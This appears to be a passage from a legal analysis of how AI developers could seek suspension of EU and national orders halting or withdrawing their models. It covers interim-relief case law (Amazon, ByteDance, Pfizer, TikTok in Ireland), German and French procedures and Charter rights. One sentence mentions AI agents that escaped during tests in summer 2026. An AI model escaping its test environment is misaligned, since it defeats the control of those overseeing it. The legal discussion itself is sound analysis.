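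ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed on almost every point. After the Commission designated it a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act in September 2023, ByteDance asked the president to suspend two sets of duties. One restricted how it could use TikTok's data to launch new products, and the other required it to give the Commission an audited description of how it profiles users and to publish an overview. ByteDance said the data restrictions could cause "existential" harm to a planned service because the market would tip towards established rivals while the case was pending.

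The president refused on 9 February 2024 without examining the other conditions. ByteDance had provided almost no figures. It assumed that users would refuse consent to the use of their data but offered no evidence. It also had not shown that rivals would occupy the market irreversibly before judgment, especially as the court had agreed to expedite the main case. The duty to publish an overview did not support its request either, because ByteDance would write the overview itself and could leave out business secrets.

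### When nobody can calculate the loss

Financial harm can also be irreparable if nobody can measure it, since a court cannot then award damages for it. The usual example is the publication of business secrets. Once Amazon's register was online, nobody could know which competitors, customers or analysts had read it or how they had used it. The vice-president therefore accepted that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm, even though it had failed to prove a lasting loss of market share.

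A company that argues its loss is impossible to quantify can easily undermine that argument by also estimating the loss. ByteDance did both before the president of the EU General Court, who found the two claims hard to reconcile. An AI developer faces the same difficulty, because an exact figure shows that the loss is serious but also suggests that money can repair it.

A developer should distinguish between the kinds of harm a single decision can cause. In the EU General Court's *JB v European Union Agency for the Space Programme* (2025), the applicant faced exclusion from EU contracts, a financial penalty and the publication of information. The EU can repay a penalty with interest, but it cannot undo publication once people have read the information. If a withdrawal order came with a public description of how to defeat the model's filters, the developer would have a much better case for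 suspending publication than for suspending the withdrawal.

### The balance of interests

A company can prove irreparable harm and still be refused a suspension, because the judge also compares the mistake of leaving an unlawful order in force with the mistake of suspending a lawful one. The main question is which mistake the final judgment could still correct.

In September 2023, in the EU General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), the president had suspended the duty to publish the register but not the duty to compile it. The Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024. It accepted that Amazon met both conditions, but gave priority to the immediate application of the law for several reasons:

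- An annulment would still be useful to Amazon, because it could then take the register down and keep its later campaigns secret.
- Nothing suggested that the duty endangered Amazon's existence or long-term development. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue.
- A suspension could delay the law's protection of users for several years. The Commission had not shown that the delay would defeat the law's aims for good, but the vice-president gave it weight anyway.
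- A suspension would free Amazon from rules that continued to bind comparable platforms.

The owners of two pornography platforms also failed to get the same duty suspended. The owner of XVideos argued that a public register would drive away advertisers and threaten its financial viability. The General Court found urgency and a prima facie case but refused to suspend the duty, and the owner lost its appeal in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed appeal*. The owner of XNXX made the same request and also lost in the EU General Court's *NKL Associates v Commission* (2025).

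Applications to suspend demands for information have had mixed results. On 24 July 2020 the General Court temporarily suspended two Commission requests for large amounts of Facebook's data, which the company said included highly sensitive personal information irrelevant to the investigations, as The Star reported. In October the court's president required Facebook to hand over the material, but allowed Commission staff to examine the sensitive personal documents only in a secure data room with the company's lawyers present.

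In 2026, Broadcom, a US chip and software company, asked the EU courts to suspend a request for information that US lawyer-client confidentiality might protect. The court's president refused because the information was probably relevant and investigators need such powers, according to *Broadcom fails in EU court bid to suspend info request* (Crofts, 2026). Granting the application could also have created a systemic risk to enforcement. A developer that objects to giving the AI Office its model weights would therefore do better to propose a secure way of inspecting them than to refuse access altogether.

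### Suspected but unproved dangers

None of these cases involved a threat to life. The courts have given public health greater weight, even where the danger was uncertain. In March 1996 the British government announced that mad cow disease had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in people, and the Commission banned exports of British beef. In July the Court of Justice refused the United Kingdom's request to suspend the ban, although it accepted that the economic damage might be partly irreparable. The same court cited this decision in Amazon's case to show that irreparable harm does not by itself decide the balance of interests.

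*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99 R) is the closest case to a halt order based on a suspected danger. Farmers mixed virginiamycin, an antibiotic made only by Pfizer, into feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists suspected that it could produce resistant bacteria that might pass to people and make related human medicines ineffective. Nobody had proved this, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first raised the concern. The Council still withdrew the antibiotic's authorisation in December 1998 and gave farmers until the end of June 1999 to stop using it.

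On 30 June 1999, the day before the ban took full effect, the president refused to suspend it. Pfizer had not convinced him that its losses were irreparable, given the whole group's resources. He also put public health ahead of Pfizer's economic interests. If the scientists were right, resistance could spread during a suspension and no later judgment could reverse it, whereas keeping the ban if they were wrong would lose Pfizer sales. The president of the Court of Justice upheld the refusal that November, and the General Court upheld the ban itself in 2002.

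The Commission would rely heavily on this reasoning if it suspected that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. At the interim stage, it would have to prove only that a real risk existed and that the harm could not be undone, not that the model was dangerous. But the developer could point to differences. The Council had banned four antibiotics at once, whereas order A removes one company's model while similar models may stay on sale, which weakens the claim that the halt makes the public safer. Amazon lost partly because a suspension would have given it an advantage over its rivals, but suspending order A would put the developer back on equal terms with them. The developer can also switch a hosted model off again within minutes if new evidence appears, although that would not undo any earlier misuse.

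The EU courts may refuse to suspend an order that they later annul. In 2000, at the request of Cambridge Healthcare Supplies, the president of the General Court suspended a Commission decision to take an appetite suppressant off the market. The president of the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in April 2001, giving more weight to protecting health than to the company's losses. In November 2002 the General Court annulled the Commission's decision, partly because the Commission lacked the power to adopt it.

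### The WhatsApp order of June 2026

The Commission itself cites the risk of irreparable harm to justify acting before it finishes an investigation. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban competing AI assistants from WhatsApp, and from 15 January 2026 only its own assistant remained. In March it readmitted rivals for a fee, which the Commission considered had the same effect as a ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore rivals' free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover.

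The Commission issued the order under competition law, which allows such orders only when there is an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once before under the current rules, against Broadcom in 2019. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the market could tip before the investigation ended, causing harm "almost impossible to repair" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

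Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and complained that large AI companies would now get a service for free that other businesses pay for, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). It had also told the Commission that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees gave them meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, published in October and summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

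Meta appealed to the General Court in August, as Ferrari and Hirst (2026) first reported in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*. Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta, announced the appeal but did not mention a request for suspension. As of 6 December 2026, no such request or ruling was publicly known. The appeal alone does not suspend the order, so Meta still has to comply.

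If Meta did seek suspension, it could cite the case of IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. In July 2001 the Commission provisionally ordered it to let competitors license its system for dividing Germany into sales areas. The court suspended that order within a few months, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. The court's president found serious grounds to doubt the Commission's legal theory and was reluctant to force a company to share its intellectual property before anyone had established an infringement.

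The IMS Health ruling would help a developer challenge interim measures under the AI Act, since these also rest on a provisional finding. The court's president might examine them more closely than a decision that follows a full evaluation. But the company's opponents in IMS Health had commercial interests at stake, while the Commission would defend an AI halt as protection against physical harm or cyberattacks.

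The developer could also cite the Commission's own view that competition in AI markets can be lost long before a final decision, and argue that a leading developer might likewise lose its position during a 90-day halt. The Commission would answer that it acted against Meta to keep a whole market open, whereas the developer wants to protect its own market share. A halt could even help smaller rivals. Ribera's statement makes a rapid and lasting shift plausible, but the developer would still have to prove with its own figures that it would lose customers and could not win them back.

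### Order A before the president

The 90-day withdrawal under order A would cost the group €270 million, or 1.35% of its annual turnover. The group would probably show a prima facie case but almost certainly not urgency. It would easily survive the loss, which also looks simple to calculate and compensate because the group itself puts it at €3 million a day.

The procedure is also slow compared with the halt. If the group applied on the day it received the order and the case moved at the pace of earlier ones, its losses would build up as follows.

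| Event | Days after the application | Cost of the halt by then |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order, as quickly as Amazon's | 22 | €66 million |
| Ruling on suspension, as quickly as ByteDance's | 81 | €243 million |
| End of the halt | 90 | €270 million |

An ordinary ruling would save the group only nine days, or €27 million. The group therefore needs a provisional order, and it should apply within days of receiving the halt order. If it waited the full two months allowed for the annulment action, the Commission could fairly question whether the matter was urgent.

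Order A's short duration gives the group one good argument on the balance of interests. The order would expire long before judgment, so an annulment could not restore the group's lost time on the market, whereas Amazon could still benefit from an annulment because its duty to publish had no end date. But the president would reach this argument only if the group had first established irreparable harm, and the Commission would reply that the short duration also limits the damage.

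A start-up would have a much better case on urgency. Suppose it earns €5 million a month, all from one model in the EU, spends €6 million a month and has €12 million in the bank. Without revenue, it would run out of money after two months, a month before the halt ended. Its €15 million in lost sales would be one-eighteenth of the large group's loss, but the halt could put it out of business. It would have to prove this with accounts, cash forecasts and evidence that no lender or investor would step in. If a large technology company controlled the start-up, the president would take that company's resources into account.

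The threat to the start-up's survival would also help it on the balance of interests, since the Court of Justice counted the lack of such a threat against Amazon. But the start-up could still lose, as the owner of XVideos did in a dispute over a register of advertisements, even though it also argued that its viability was at stake. If the Commission had credible evidence that the start-up's model helped people attack hospitals, the president would probably let the company fail rather than allow the model back online. The start-up would have better prospects if the evidence was weak and it proposed a restricted service that removed most of the risk.

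The large group might argue instead that the halt would make it lose a technical lead whose value nobody can calculate in money. This argument is weak against Order A, which only stops sales in the EU. The group can continue its research, train the next model and sell the current one elsewhere. It would need to show that it depends on European users for something it cannot replace, such as feedback that improves the model. It would also have to explain why customers who can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon could not switch back just as easily.

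The claim would be stronger against an order that stopped training, if the Commission had the power to issue one. Competitors would move ahead during the pause, and no accountant could say with confidence what the next model would have earned if it had been released three months earlier. The court's president might accept that this loss cannot be quantified if the group supplied evidence of its lead and of what earlier delays had cost developers. The group should then leave out any estimate of the total, or explain why its estimate covers only part of the harm.

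## Asking a national court to suspend an order

A developer that challenges a national halt order will usually also ask for a stay, because the judgment may come long after the halt has ended. National courts often grant stays more readily than the EU courts, and in Germany filing a challenge can suspend an order automatically. But a national judge must apply the EU courts' strict conditions if the developer is really challenging an EU act.

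### Which test applies

The Court of Justice laid down this rule in *Zuckerfabrik* (1991). German customs authorities had demanded a levy from two German sugar producers, who argued that the European regulation behind it was invalid. The German courts could not strike down the regulation, so they asked whether they could suspend the demand for payment. The Court said they could, on the conditions it applies to its own interim orders. The national judge must have serious doubts about the EU act's validity and must refer that question to the Court of Justice, unless it is already pending there. The applicant must face serious and irreparable damage, and the judge must take account of the EU's interest in having its law applied.

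In *Atlanta* (1995), banana importers wanted extra import licences that an EU regulation denied them. The Court allowed national judges to grant this kind of interim relief too, but required them to respect any ruling of the EU courts on the same act, including one on interim relief. If the president of the General Court has refused to suspend a Commission decision against a model, the developer cannot expect a German judge to accept the same grounds for suspending the national order that enforces the decision.

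National rules on interim relief apply if the claimant isn't challenging an EU act. In *Unibet* (2007), a betting company argued that a Swedish ban on promoting its services infringed EU law. The Court of Justice left the conditions for interim relief to Swedish law. National rules must still meet the EU's usual requirements of equivalence with domestic claims and effectiveness in practice.

A developer can therefore influence which test applies by choosing its arguments. It must meet the *Zuckerfabrik* conditions if it challenges the Commission decision behind a German ban, but German rules apply if it challenges only defects in the ban itself.

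### TikTok's stay in Ireland

A dispute between TikTok and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the supervision of TikTok for the whole EU, tested the boundary between the two regimes. On 30 April 2025 the DPC found that TikTok had failed to show that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it remotely. It imposed fines totalling €530 million and ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers after six months. TikTok appealed to the Irish High Court, which automatically suspended the fines, but it had to ask for a stay of the suspension order.

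In *TikTok Technology Limited v Data Protection Commission*, Mulcahy (2025) granted the stay on 13 November 2025. The DPC had argued for the *Zuckerfabrik* test on the ground that its decision was a joint European act, since regulators across Europe had seen the draft and none had formally objected. The judge disagreed. Under EU privacy law, such a decision is the act of the regulator that adopts it, and challenges go to that regulator's national courts under national procedure. TikTok could not have brought an action for annulment in Luxembourg, so there was no EU procedure for the national test to match.

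The AI Act doesn't prescribe a test for stays in national courts either, so the same reasoning would probably cover an order by a national AI regulator. It might not cover a privacy order that carries out a binding ruling of the European Data Protection Board. Mulcahy thought that the EU test would apply if a company challenged the Board's ruling.

The existing Irish test comes from *Okunade*, a 2012 deportation case. TikTok first needed an arguable case, and the DPC conceded that it had one. The judge then had to find the solution with the least risk of injustice. TikTok said it would have to move thousands of jobs out of China and would not regain full capacity until 2029. Its experts estimated US$1.716 billion in lost profit in Europe over three years and US$3.105 billion in extra staff costs elsewhere in the group. The DPC's expert replied that even these losses would not threaten the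 group's stability.

The judge accepted that TikTok's losses, including lost know-how and damage to its brand, were essentially financial, but he found that damages would not be an adequate remedy for two reasons. First, TikTok might be unable to recover them. A statute protects the DPC from lawsuits, and although it might not block a claim under EU law, TikTok would have no such claim if it won its appeal on purely Irish grounds. Second, nobody could reliably calculate the loss, because no company in the industry had gone through a comparable disruption. The EU courts would have disregarded the first reason but do take unquantifiable losses into account, so the judge thought that TikTok would have passed the EU test too, though more narrowly.

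Several facts then favoured a stay:

- The DPC had investigated for more than three and a half years and had not used its urgency procedure, which allows provisional measures for up to three months. The judge inferred that a few more months would not greatly increase the risk.
- The DPC had found that TikTok had not proved the data was safe, not that the data was unsafe. Its formal finding of a breach also covered only the period up to May 2023, before TikTok completed many of its new safeguards.
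- TikTok gave uncontested evidence that no Chinese authority had ever asked it for European users' data, and the DPC acknowledged that the level of risk was uncertain.
- The court could hear the main appeal by March 2026, about when the order would otherwise have taken effect.

Against this, TikTok had about 159 million monthly users in Europe, many of them young, whose fundamental rights were at stake. It had also admitted in March 2025 that some European data had been stored in China by mistake. The judge limited the risk by making the stay conditional on TikTok pursuing its appeal quickly and telling all its users about the DPC's findings in plain language.

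The judge in the TikTok case refused to consider a security expert's report because it relied on dangers, such as malicious hackers, that the DPC had not cited in its decision. An authority that halts an AI model over cyberattacks could therefore struggle to defend the order at the stay stage by citing the risk of biological weapons. The judge also would not let TikTok reargue disputed facts that the DPC had already decided, so a developer would do better to show that the authority never assessed a particular safeguard than to ask a judge to choose between two sets of test results.

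### The Supreme Court's stricter test

The DPC appealed, and on 30 April 2026 the Irish Supreme Court left the stay in place but made future stays harder to obtain ([2026] IESC 27). Mr Justice Brian Murray agreed that Irish law applied. According to Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*, he would have found it "astonishing" if EU law had displaced national rules without any sign that the legislature intended it to. The court did not refer the question to the Court of Justice because it considered the answer clear enough.

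But an order protecting millions of users differs from a deportation order, which directly affects one person or a few. Byrne Wallace Shields' *Pressing the regulatory pause button pre-trial* (2026) explains that the court likened the DPC's decision to general legislation and called stays of such decisions "wholly exceptional". The new test, at paragraph 114 of the judgment, has seven points, summarised here from Matheson's *Raising the bar*:

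1. The applicant must have at least a stateable case.
2. Save in the most unusual circumstances, if ever, it must also have a strong case, meaning a ground "sufficiently clear and weighty" that it is likely to succeed at trial.
3. If the applicant has a realistic prospect of damages that would largely make good the harm, the court should rarely grant a stay.
4. If it has no basis for a damages claim, the court should not ask whether the harm can be calculated.
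5. The court weighs the irreparable harm to an applicant that later wins against the damage a stay would do to the public interest. Both sides must identify the specific harm they rely on.
6. If the law protects service users or the public, the court should rarely grant a stay that would jeopardise that protection.
7. The irrecoverable cost of complying is not enough by itself, even if the court later quashes the decision. The applicant needs significantly more, such as a clear and substantial disproportion between its own harm and the harm to the public interest.

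The second and seventh points would hurt a large AI developer most. An arguable complaint about a new statute would satisfy the EU courts' first condition but not the Irish one. A developer would have its best chance of showing a strong case on a short legal point, such as that the statute does not cover models in training. This would be much harder if the case depended on whether a model can really help someone build a weapon, since a judge cannot resolve a dispute between technical experts on written statements alone.

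Under the seventh point, compliance costs are part of doing business in a regulated sector. The €270 million cost of Order B would therefore not justify a stay unless the developer could also show that the halt did little for public safety.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether TikTok had a strong case, because the High Court had already heard the main appeal in March. Murray said that if TikTok's case was strong, the stay would have been justified, because the risk to users was not significant and the effect on the company would have been "immense". The court kept the stay in force until the DPC chose to raise the matter again with the High Court.

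### What became of the order

In *Tiktok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commission* (Mulcahy, 2026), decided on 3 June 2026, the High Court rejected most of TikTok's main appeal but set aside the DPC's orders. It upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law, but found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's newer safeguards did not justify a different order. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) reports that these errors did not affect the findings of infringement but may have affected the orders, so the court sent the question of what to order back to the DPC. The court upheld the DPC's power to impose fines and dealt with the amount in a separate judgment on 30 June.

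TikTok could continue the transfers in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*. The DPC said in June that it would decide on new sanctions "in the coming period", according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026). As of 6 December 2026, no replacement order was publicly known.

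Without the stay, TikTok would have started an expensive and partly irreversible reorganisation to comply with an order that the court later set aside. The outcome also shows why a developer should challenge the remedy separately from the finding of a breach. A court may agree that a model broke the rules but still find that the authority did not properly consider whether a new filter made withdrawal unnecessary.

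### How an emergency would differ

Most of the facts that helped TikTok would be missing in a real emergency. Suppose an Irish authority learns on Monday that criminals are using a model to break into hospitals, and orders the developer to take it offline by Tuesday. The authority has acted at once and has evidence of ongoing harm, and the victims never chose to use the model. Under the sixth point of the Irish test, a judge would rarely grant a stay that left them exposed.

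A temporary stay would also have more effect on a short emergency halt. The High Court gave TikTok a temporary stay in June 2025 and continued it until the November ruling. Those five months did little to undermine an order that gave TikTok six months to comply, but a stay of that length would outlast a 90-day halt. A judge who temporarily stays a short emergency order may in effect be deciding the whole case, and so has good reason to hear the authority first, even if only for an hour.

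However, if the authority keeps a model offline for months without testing the developer's repair, its claim of urgency begins to resemble that of the DPC, which investigated for years and then asked the court to treat the risk as pressing. A developer refused a stay in the first week could therefore apply again with evidence of what had changed.

### Germany

Under German law, unlike EU law, an administrative objection or a lawsuit against an order normally suspends it (section 80(1) of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure). A developer could therefore file an objection and keep training.

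Emergency orders usually fall under an exception. A statute can remove the suspensive effect, as Germany's Infection Protection Act does for orders against epidemics. The authority can also order immediate enforcement, but it must explain in writing why the public interest cannot wait for the outcome of the challenge. It can omit this explanation only if delay would endanger life, health or property and it labels the order an emergency measure.

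The developer can then apply to the administrative court under section 80(5), even before it files its lawsuit. The judges first quickly assess whether the order is lawful. If it is clearly unlawful, they suspend it, since the public has no interest in enforcing an unlawful order. If it is clearly lawful, the application normally fails. If they cannot tell, they weigh the consequences of suspending the order against those of leaving it in force. If a statute has removed the suspensive effect, the developer starts at a disadvantage, because the legislature has already prioritized immediate enforcement.

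The developer does not have to prove irreparable harm, as it would before the EU courts in Luxembourg. The court weighs financial loss even when it is easy to calculate. It can also attach conditions, require security or reverse measures the authority has already carried out. Either side can ask the court to change its ruling if circumstances change.

A developer that loses can appeal to the higher administrative court, and after that it can ask the Federal Constitutional Court for a temporary injunction under section 32 of the Constitutional Court Act. Unless the constitutional complaint is clearly inadmissible or unfounded, the judges normally compare the consequences of refusing the injunction if the complaint later succeeds with those of granting it if the complaint later fails. They apply a strict standard, and an injunction lapses after six months unless the court renews it.

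Two rulings from April 2020 show how the comparison can change within weeks. On 10 April the court refused to suspend Hesse's ban on church services over Easter. It recognised a very serious interference with religious freedom but gave more weight to the danger to life early in the pandemic. On 29 April it granted partial relief to a Muslim association in Lower Saxony that wanted to hold Friday prayers during Ramadan. The association had offered precautions such as masks and marked places, but the state's ban allowed no exceptions. The court ruled that the authorities must be able to approve services case by case. A developer facing a blanket halt should likewise propose a specific, supervised way to continue and ask for an exception.

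### France

France has a faster procedure for serious cases. Under Article L. 521-2 of the Code of Administrative Justice, a judge can order any measure needed to protect a fundamental freedom that a public authority has infringed in a serious and manifestly unlawful way. The judge should rule within 48 hours, though missing this deadline carries no sanction. French courts treat the freedom to run a business as a fundamental freedom, so a company can use the procedure. The company must show that it needs protection almost immediately, and financial loss is not always enough to show this.

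A separate procedure under Article L. 521-1 has no 48-hour target but sets a lower legal threshold. The developer must show urgency and a serious doubt about the order's lawfulness, and must also file a challenge to the order itself. This is probably the better route when a halt raises a difficult question about a new statute, because such a question rarely amounts to a manifest illegality.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, used the 48-hour procedure throughout the pandemic:

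- On 18 May 2020 it ordered the government to replace its general ban on gatherings in places of worship within eight days. The government already allowed gatherings of up to ten people elsewhere, so the judge found the absolute ban disproportionate and manifestly unlawful.
- On 11 December 2020 it refused to reopen ski lifts. It accepted that the closure badly hurt mountain resorts, but thought the government could lawfully try to limit the flow of holidaymakers while infection rates were high.
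- On 23 December 2020 it refused to reopen theatres and cinemas. It said the mere persistence of the virus could not justify closing them when their precautions kept the risk low, but found the closure justified because the epidemic was worsening and a new variant had appeared in Britain.

The worship ruling helped the applicants because the government's own rules showed that a milder measure was workable. A developer could make the same argument if the authority halted its model but let rivals run similar ones behind a filter. The December rulings would help the authority, because they would let it rely on a danger that is growing and not yet well understood. But the theatre ruling also limits that argument, because an authority must point to something worse than a permanent background risk. In later rulings on the closures themselves, judges had more time and also examined whether governments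 had treated comparable businesses alike.

In May 2024 the French government blocked TikTok in New Caledonia during deadly riots. Users and civil liberties groups asked the Conseil d'État to lift the block through the 48-hour procedure. The court refused on 23 May because they had not shown concretely why they needed relief at once. The government restored access a few days later. In April 2025 the Conseil d'État ruled that the block had been unlawful, partly because the government had not first considered less drastic measures. Since a strong legal case may not be enough to get an order suspended, an AI developer should document hour by hour how the halt is affecting it and its customers, even if it thinks the order is obviously unlawful.

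### Suing to obtain a halt

Sometimes an authority or a private group asks the court to stop a developer's training. The developer is then the defendant, and the party that wants the halt has to justify it.

In 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction, which the court refused on 23 May. After a quick examination, the court found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest in developing AI and did not need users' consent, especially as users could object or make their posts private. It also noted that the DPC, Meta's lead privacy regulator, had not acted to stop the training. Hamburg's data protection authority had begun its own urgent procedure against Meta but dropped it after the ruling.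 In August another German court refused a similar application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it saw no urgency.

The consumer association had a serious argument that the harm would be irreversible, since a company cannot easily remove a person's posts from a model that has learned from them. But this argument does not help a claimant who cannot show that the training is probably unlawful. A private claimant in Germany may also owe the other side damages if it enforces an injunction that later proves to have been unjustified from the start. An association that stopped a training run costing €3 million a day could face a claim far larger than it could pay.

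A public authority is better placed to sue. In August 2024 the DPC, for the first time, used its power to seek urgent court orders, asking the Irish High Court to restrict how X, the social network, used European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X called the proposed order unwarranted, but on 8 August it agreed to stop using data it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. The DPC ended the case in September, when X made that commitment permanent, so the judge never decided whether the training was lawful. Grok stayed available throughout. The DPC obtained this limit on training data within weeks, whereas its order against TikTok, adopted after years of investigation, never took effect.

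People who fear an AI model can also ask a court to make the government act. In March 2020, a union of young doctors used the French 48-hour procedure to request a total lockdown, including home deliveries of food. The Conseil d'État refused because such a lockdown could itself endanger health and supplies, but it gave the government 48 hours to clarify or reconsider several exceptions to the existing rules. Courts usually let authorities choose how to respond to a danger, so a group seeking a complete halt to AI training would probably get, at most, an order to reconsider or tighten existing safeguards.

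### Order B before a German court

Order B, the 90-day training halt that costs the group €3 million a day, rests on a German emergency statute. No EU act is in dispute, so section 80 applies rather than the *Zuckerfabrik* conditions. The group could file an objection on 1 March 2027 and resume training the same day if the statute did not remove the objection's suspensive effect and the authority forgot to order immediate enforcement. The authority would be unlikely to forget this if it considered the run dangerous.

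The group should therefore apply for a stay at once and argue first that the order lacks a legal basis. If the statute covers only epidemics or natural disasters, a court could find the order clearly unlawful and suspend it. A general power to avert serious dangers would make the outcome less certain. German courts require parliament itself to set the essential conditions for serious restrictions of basic rights, but early in the pandemic many accepted a broadly worded power as a temporary basis for closures. They might do the same for a first, short halt of AI training but be less willing to accept a renewal.

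If the judges cannot decide the case on the law, they must weigh the consequences. The €270 million loss counts in favour of suspension, although the group can absorb it. The group can usually save its work and restart the run from the same point, so it loses time but not the model. The authority would have to explain how a model still in training could harm anyone outside the data centre. It could cite the AI agents that escaped during tests in the summer of 2026, but those escapes are a stronger argument for restricting tests than for banning all computation.

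A conditional stay would suit such a case. The group might continue the run offline, not use the model internally, and pause at agreed points so that the authority's experts could test it. The court would be less likely to accept this if the authority had credible evidence that the next stage of training would itself create the danger, or that the group had already broken similar promises.

If the court granted the stay after three weeks, the halt would have cost €63 million and the group would avoid the remaining €207 million. If the court refused and the higher administrative court reversed the refusal five weeks later, the group would save €102 million. By the time the group's EU subsidiary could apply to the Federal Constitutional Court as a last resort, much of the 90 days would have passed. That weakens the group's claim that it urgently needs protection, unless the authority is preparing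 to extend the halt.

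## Proportionality and business freedom under the EU Charter

After ruling on suspension, a court must still decide whether the halt order was lawful. If the authority had the power to act and followed the procedure, the developer's main remaining argument is that the order restricts its Charter rights more than the danger justifies. EU judges decide this with a proportionality test, which they apply leniently to measures that protect health or safety. The size of the developer's loss rarely decides the case. A developer has better prospects if it can show that the authority lacked sound evidence or overlooked a milder measure that would have worked.

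### The rights a developer would plead

Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business, which includes carrying on a commercial activity, choosing business partners and setting prices. A halt order interferes with this freedom, but the Court of Justice protects it less strongly than most Charter rights. In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), a pay-TV company had bought exclusive Austrian rights to Europa League football. EU law required it to let other broadcasters show clips of up to 90 seconds in news programmes. Sky could charge only the extra cost of providing access to its signal, which was zero, although the public broadcaster had earlier paid €700 a minute. The Court found an interference with Article 16 but upheld the rule. It held that authorities may subject business freedom to "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest, partly because Article 16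 recognises it only "in accordance with" EU and national law.

Article 17 protects property. It distinguishes between taking possessions, which requires fair compensation, and regulating their use, which the general interest can justify (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 17*). A 90-day halt regulates use, since the developer keeps its chips and its model. Future sales are harder to protect, because Article 17 does not cover mere commercial opportunities. Sky's broadcasting rights had value as assets, but Sky signed its contract 20 months after the EU rule on news clips entered into force, so it could not claim a protected right to charge more for clips. The Commission could make the same argument against a developer that trained its model after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 17 has the same meaning as the Convention's property right, on which there is much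 more case law.

Under Article 13, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". A developer could present a training run as an experiment, since nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until training ends. The authority would answer that the run makes a commercial product. The EU courts have not settled whether Article 13 covers such work. In the best-known ruling on the article, from 2020, the Court of Justice found that Hungarian conditions that drove the Central European University's US degree programmes out of Budapest breached both academic freedom and Article 16.

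Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the right to receive information. Whether a model's answers are the developer's own expression remains an open question. The users' right to receive information is easier to establish, so Article 11 supports a stronger challenge to the withdrawal of a public model than to a halt on an unfinished one.

Developers have a tactical reason to argue that a halt restricts their freedom of expression, because EU judges sometimes review interference with personal and political freedoms more strictly than interference with business freedom. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store everyone's traffic data, and held that the serious interference with privacy reduced the legislature's discretion. But a company can still lose on freedom of expression, as RT France did in July 2022,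 when the General Court upheld a temporary EU ban on its broadcasts. The Council had adopted the ban within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### When the Charter binds a member state

The Charter applies to order A because the Commission issued it, but applies to a national order only if the national authority was implementing EU law. Peers (2014) identifies *Fransson* (2013) as the leading case on that condition. In that case, the Charter applied to a Swedish fisherman's prosecution for VAT offences because EU law regulates VAT in detail, even though it left the penalties to Sweden. A loose connection to EU law is not enough, so in *Siragusa* (2014) a Sicilian landowner could not rely on the Charter against an order to undo building work in a protected landscape, although EU law also deals with the environment.

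A German order that carries out a Commission decision clearly implements EU law. It is less clear whether order B, which stops a training run under a German emergency statute, does so. The group's EU subsidiary could argue that the order obstructs cross-border services, for example if customers in other member states pay to use the cluster. In *Pfleger* (2014), a case about Austrian gambling rules, the Court of Justice held that a state must respect the Charter when it justifies such an obstacle.

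The subsidiary could also cite the AI Act's preamble, which says the Act prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it authorises them to. But a developer that used the Act's research exclusion to avoid Commission oversight of its training runs would weaken its claim that a national order to stop training falls within EU law. If the Charter does not apply, the developer can still rely on the German constitution and the Convention.

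In February 2026, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broad view of when the Charter applies. Hungary had refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a commercial radio station, and defended the refusal as a matter of media law. The Court held that the refusal also decided who could use a radio frequency, which EU telecoms law regulates, so Hungary had to respect the Charter. A developer could similarly argue that the Charter applies to a national order presented as a security measure, because the order also regulates a product covered by the AI Act.

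### Legal basis, essence and aim

Under Article 52(1), a restriction of a Charter right must have a basis in law and respect the essence of that right. It must also pursue an aim of general interest and be suitable and necessary for achieving it. Its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim.

The law must give companies some idea of when the authority may intervene. In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), Greek law let the labour minister block mass redundancies by reference to the labour market and the interests of the national economy. The Court of Justice found these criteria too vague for an employer to know when the minister would use the power. A developer could make the same objection to Article 93 of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would reply that the Act's duties on systemic risk and its evaluation procedure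 make the power predictable enough.

An order violates the essence of a right if it leaves nothing meaningful of that right. Sky could still broadcast its matches and sell its rights, so the essence of its business freedom was intact. A group that must pause one training run can likewise sell its existing models and continue other research. A company whose only business is training very large models would have a stronger argument that the essence is violated if the law bans all such training with no end date.

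An emergency halt is unlikely to fail for lack of a legitimate aim. Protecting people from biological weapons or cyberattacks qualifies, and a developer would need evidence of a hidden motive, such as protecting a European competitor, to dispute that this was the real aim.

### How closely the judges look

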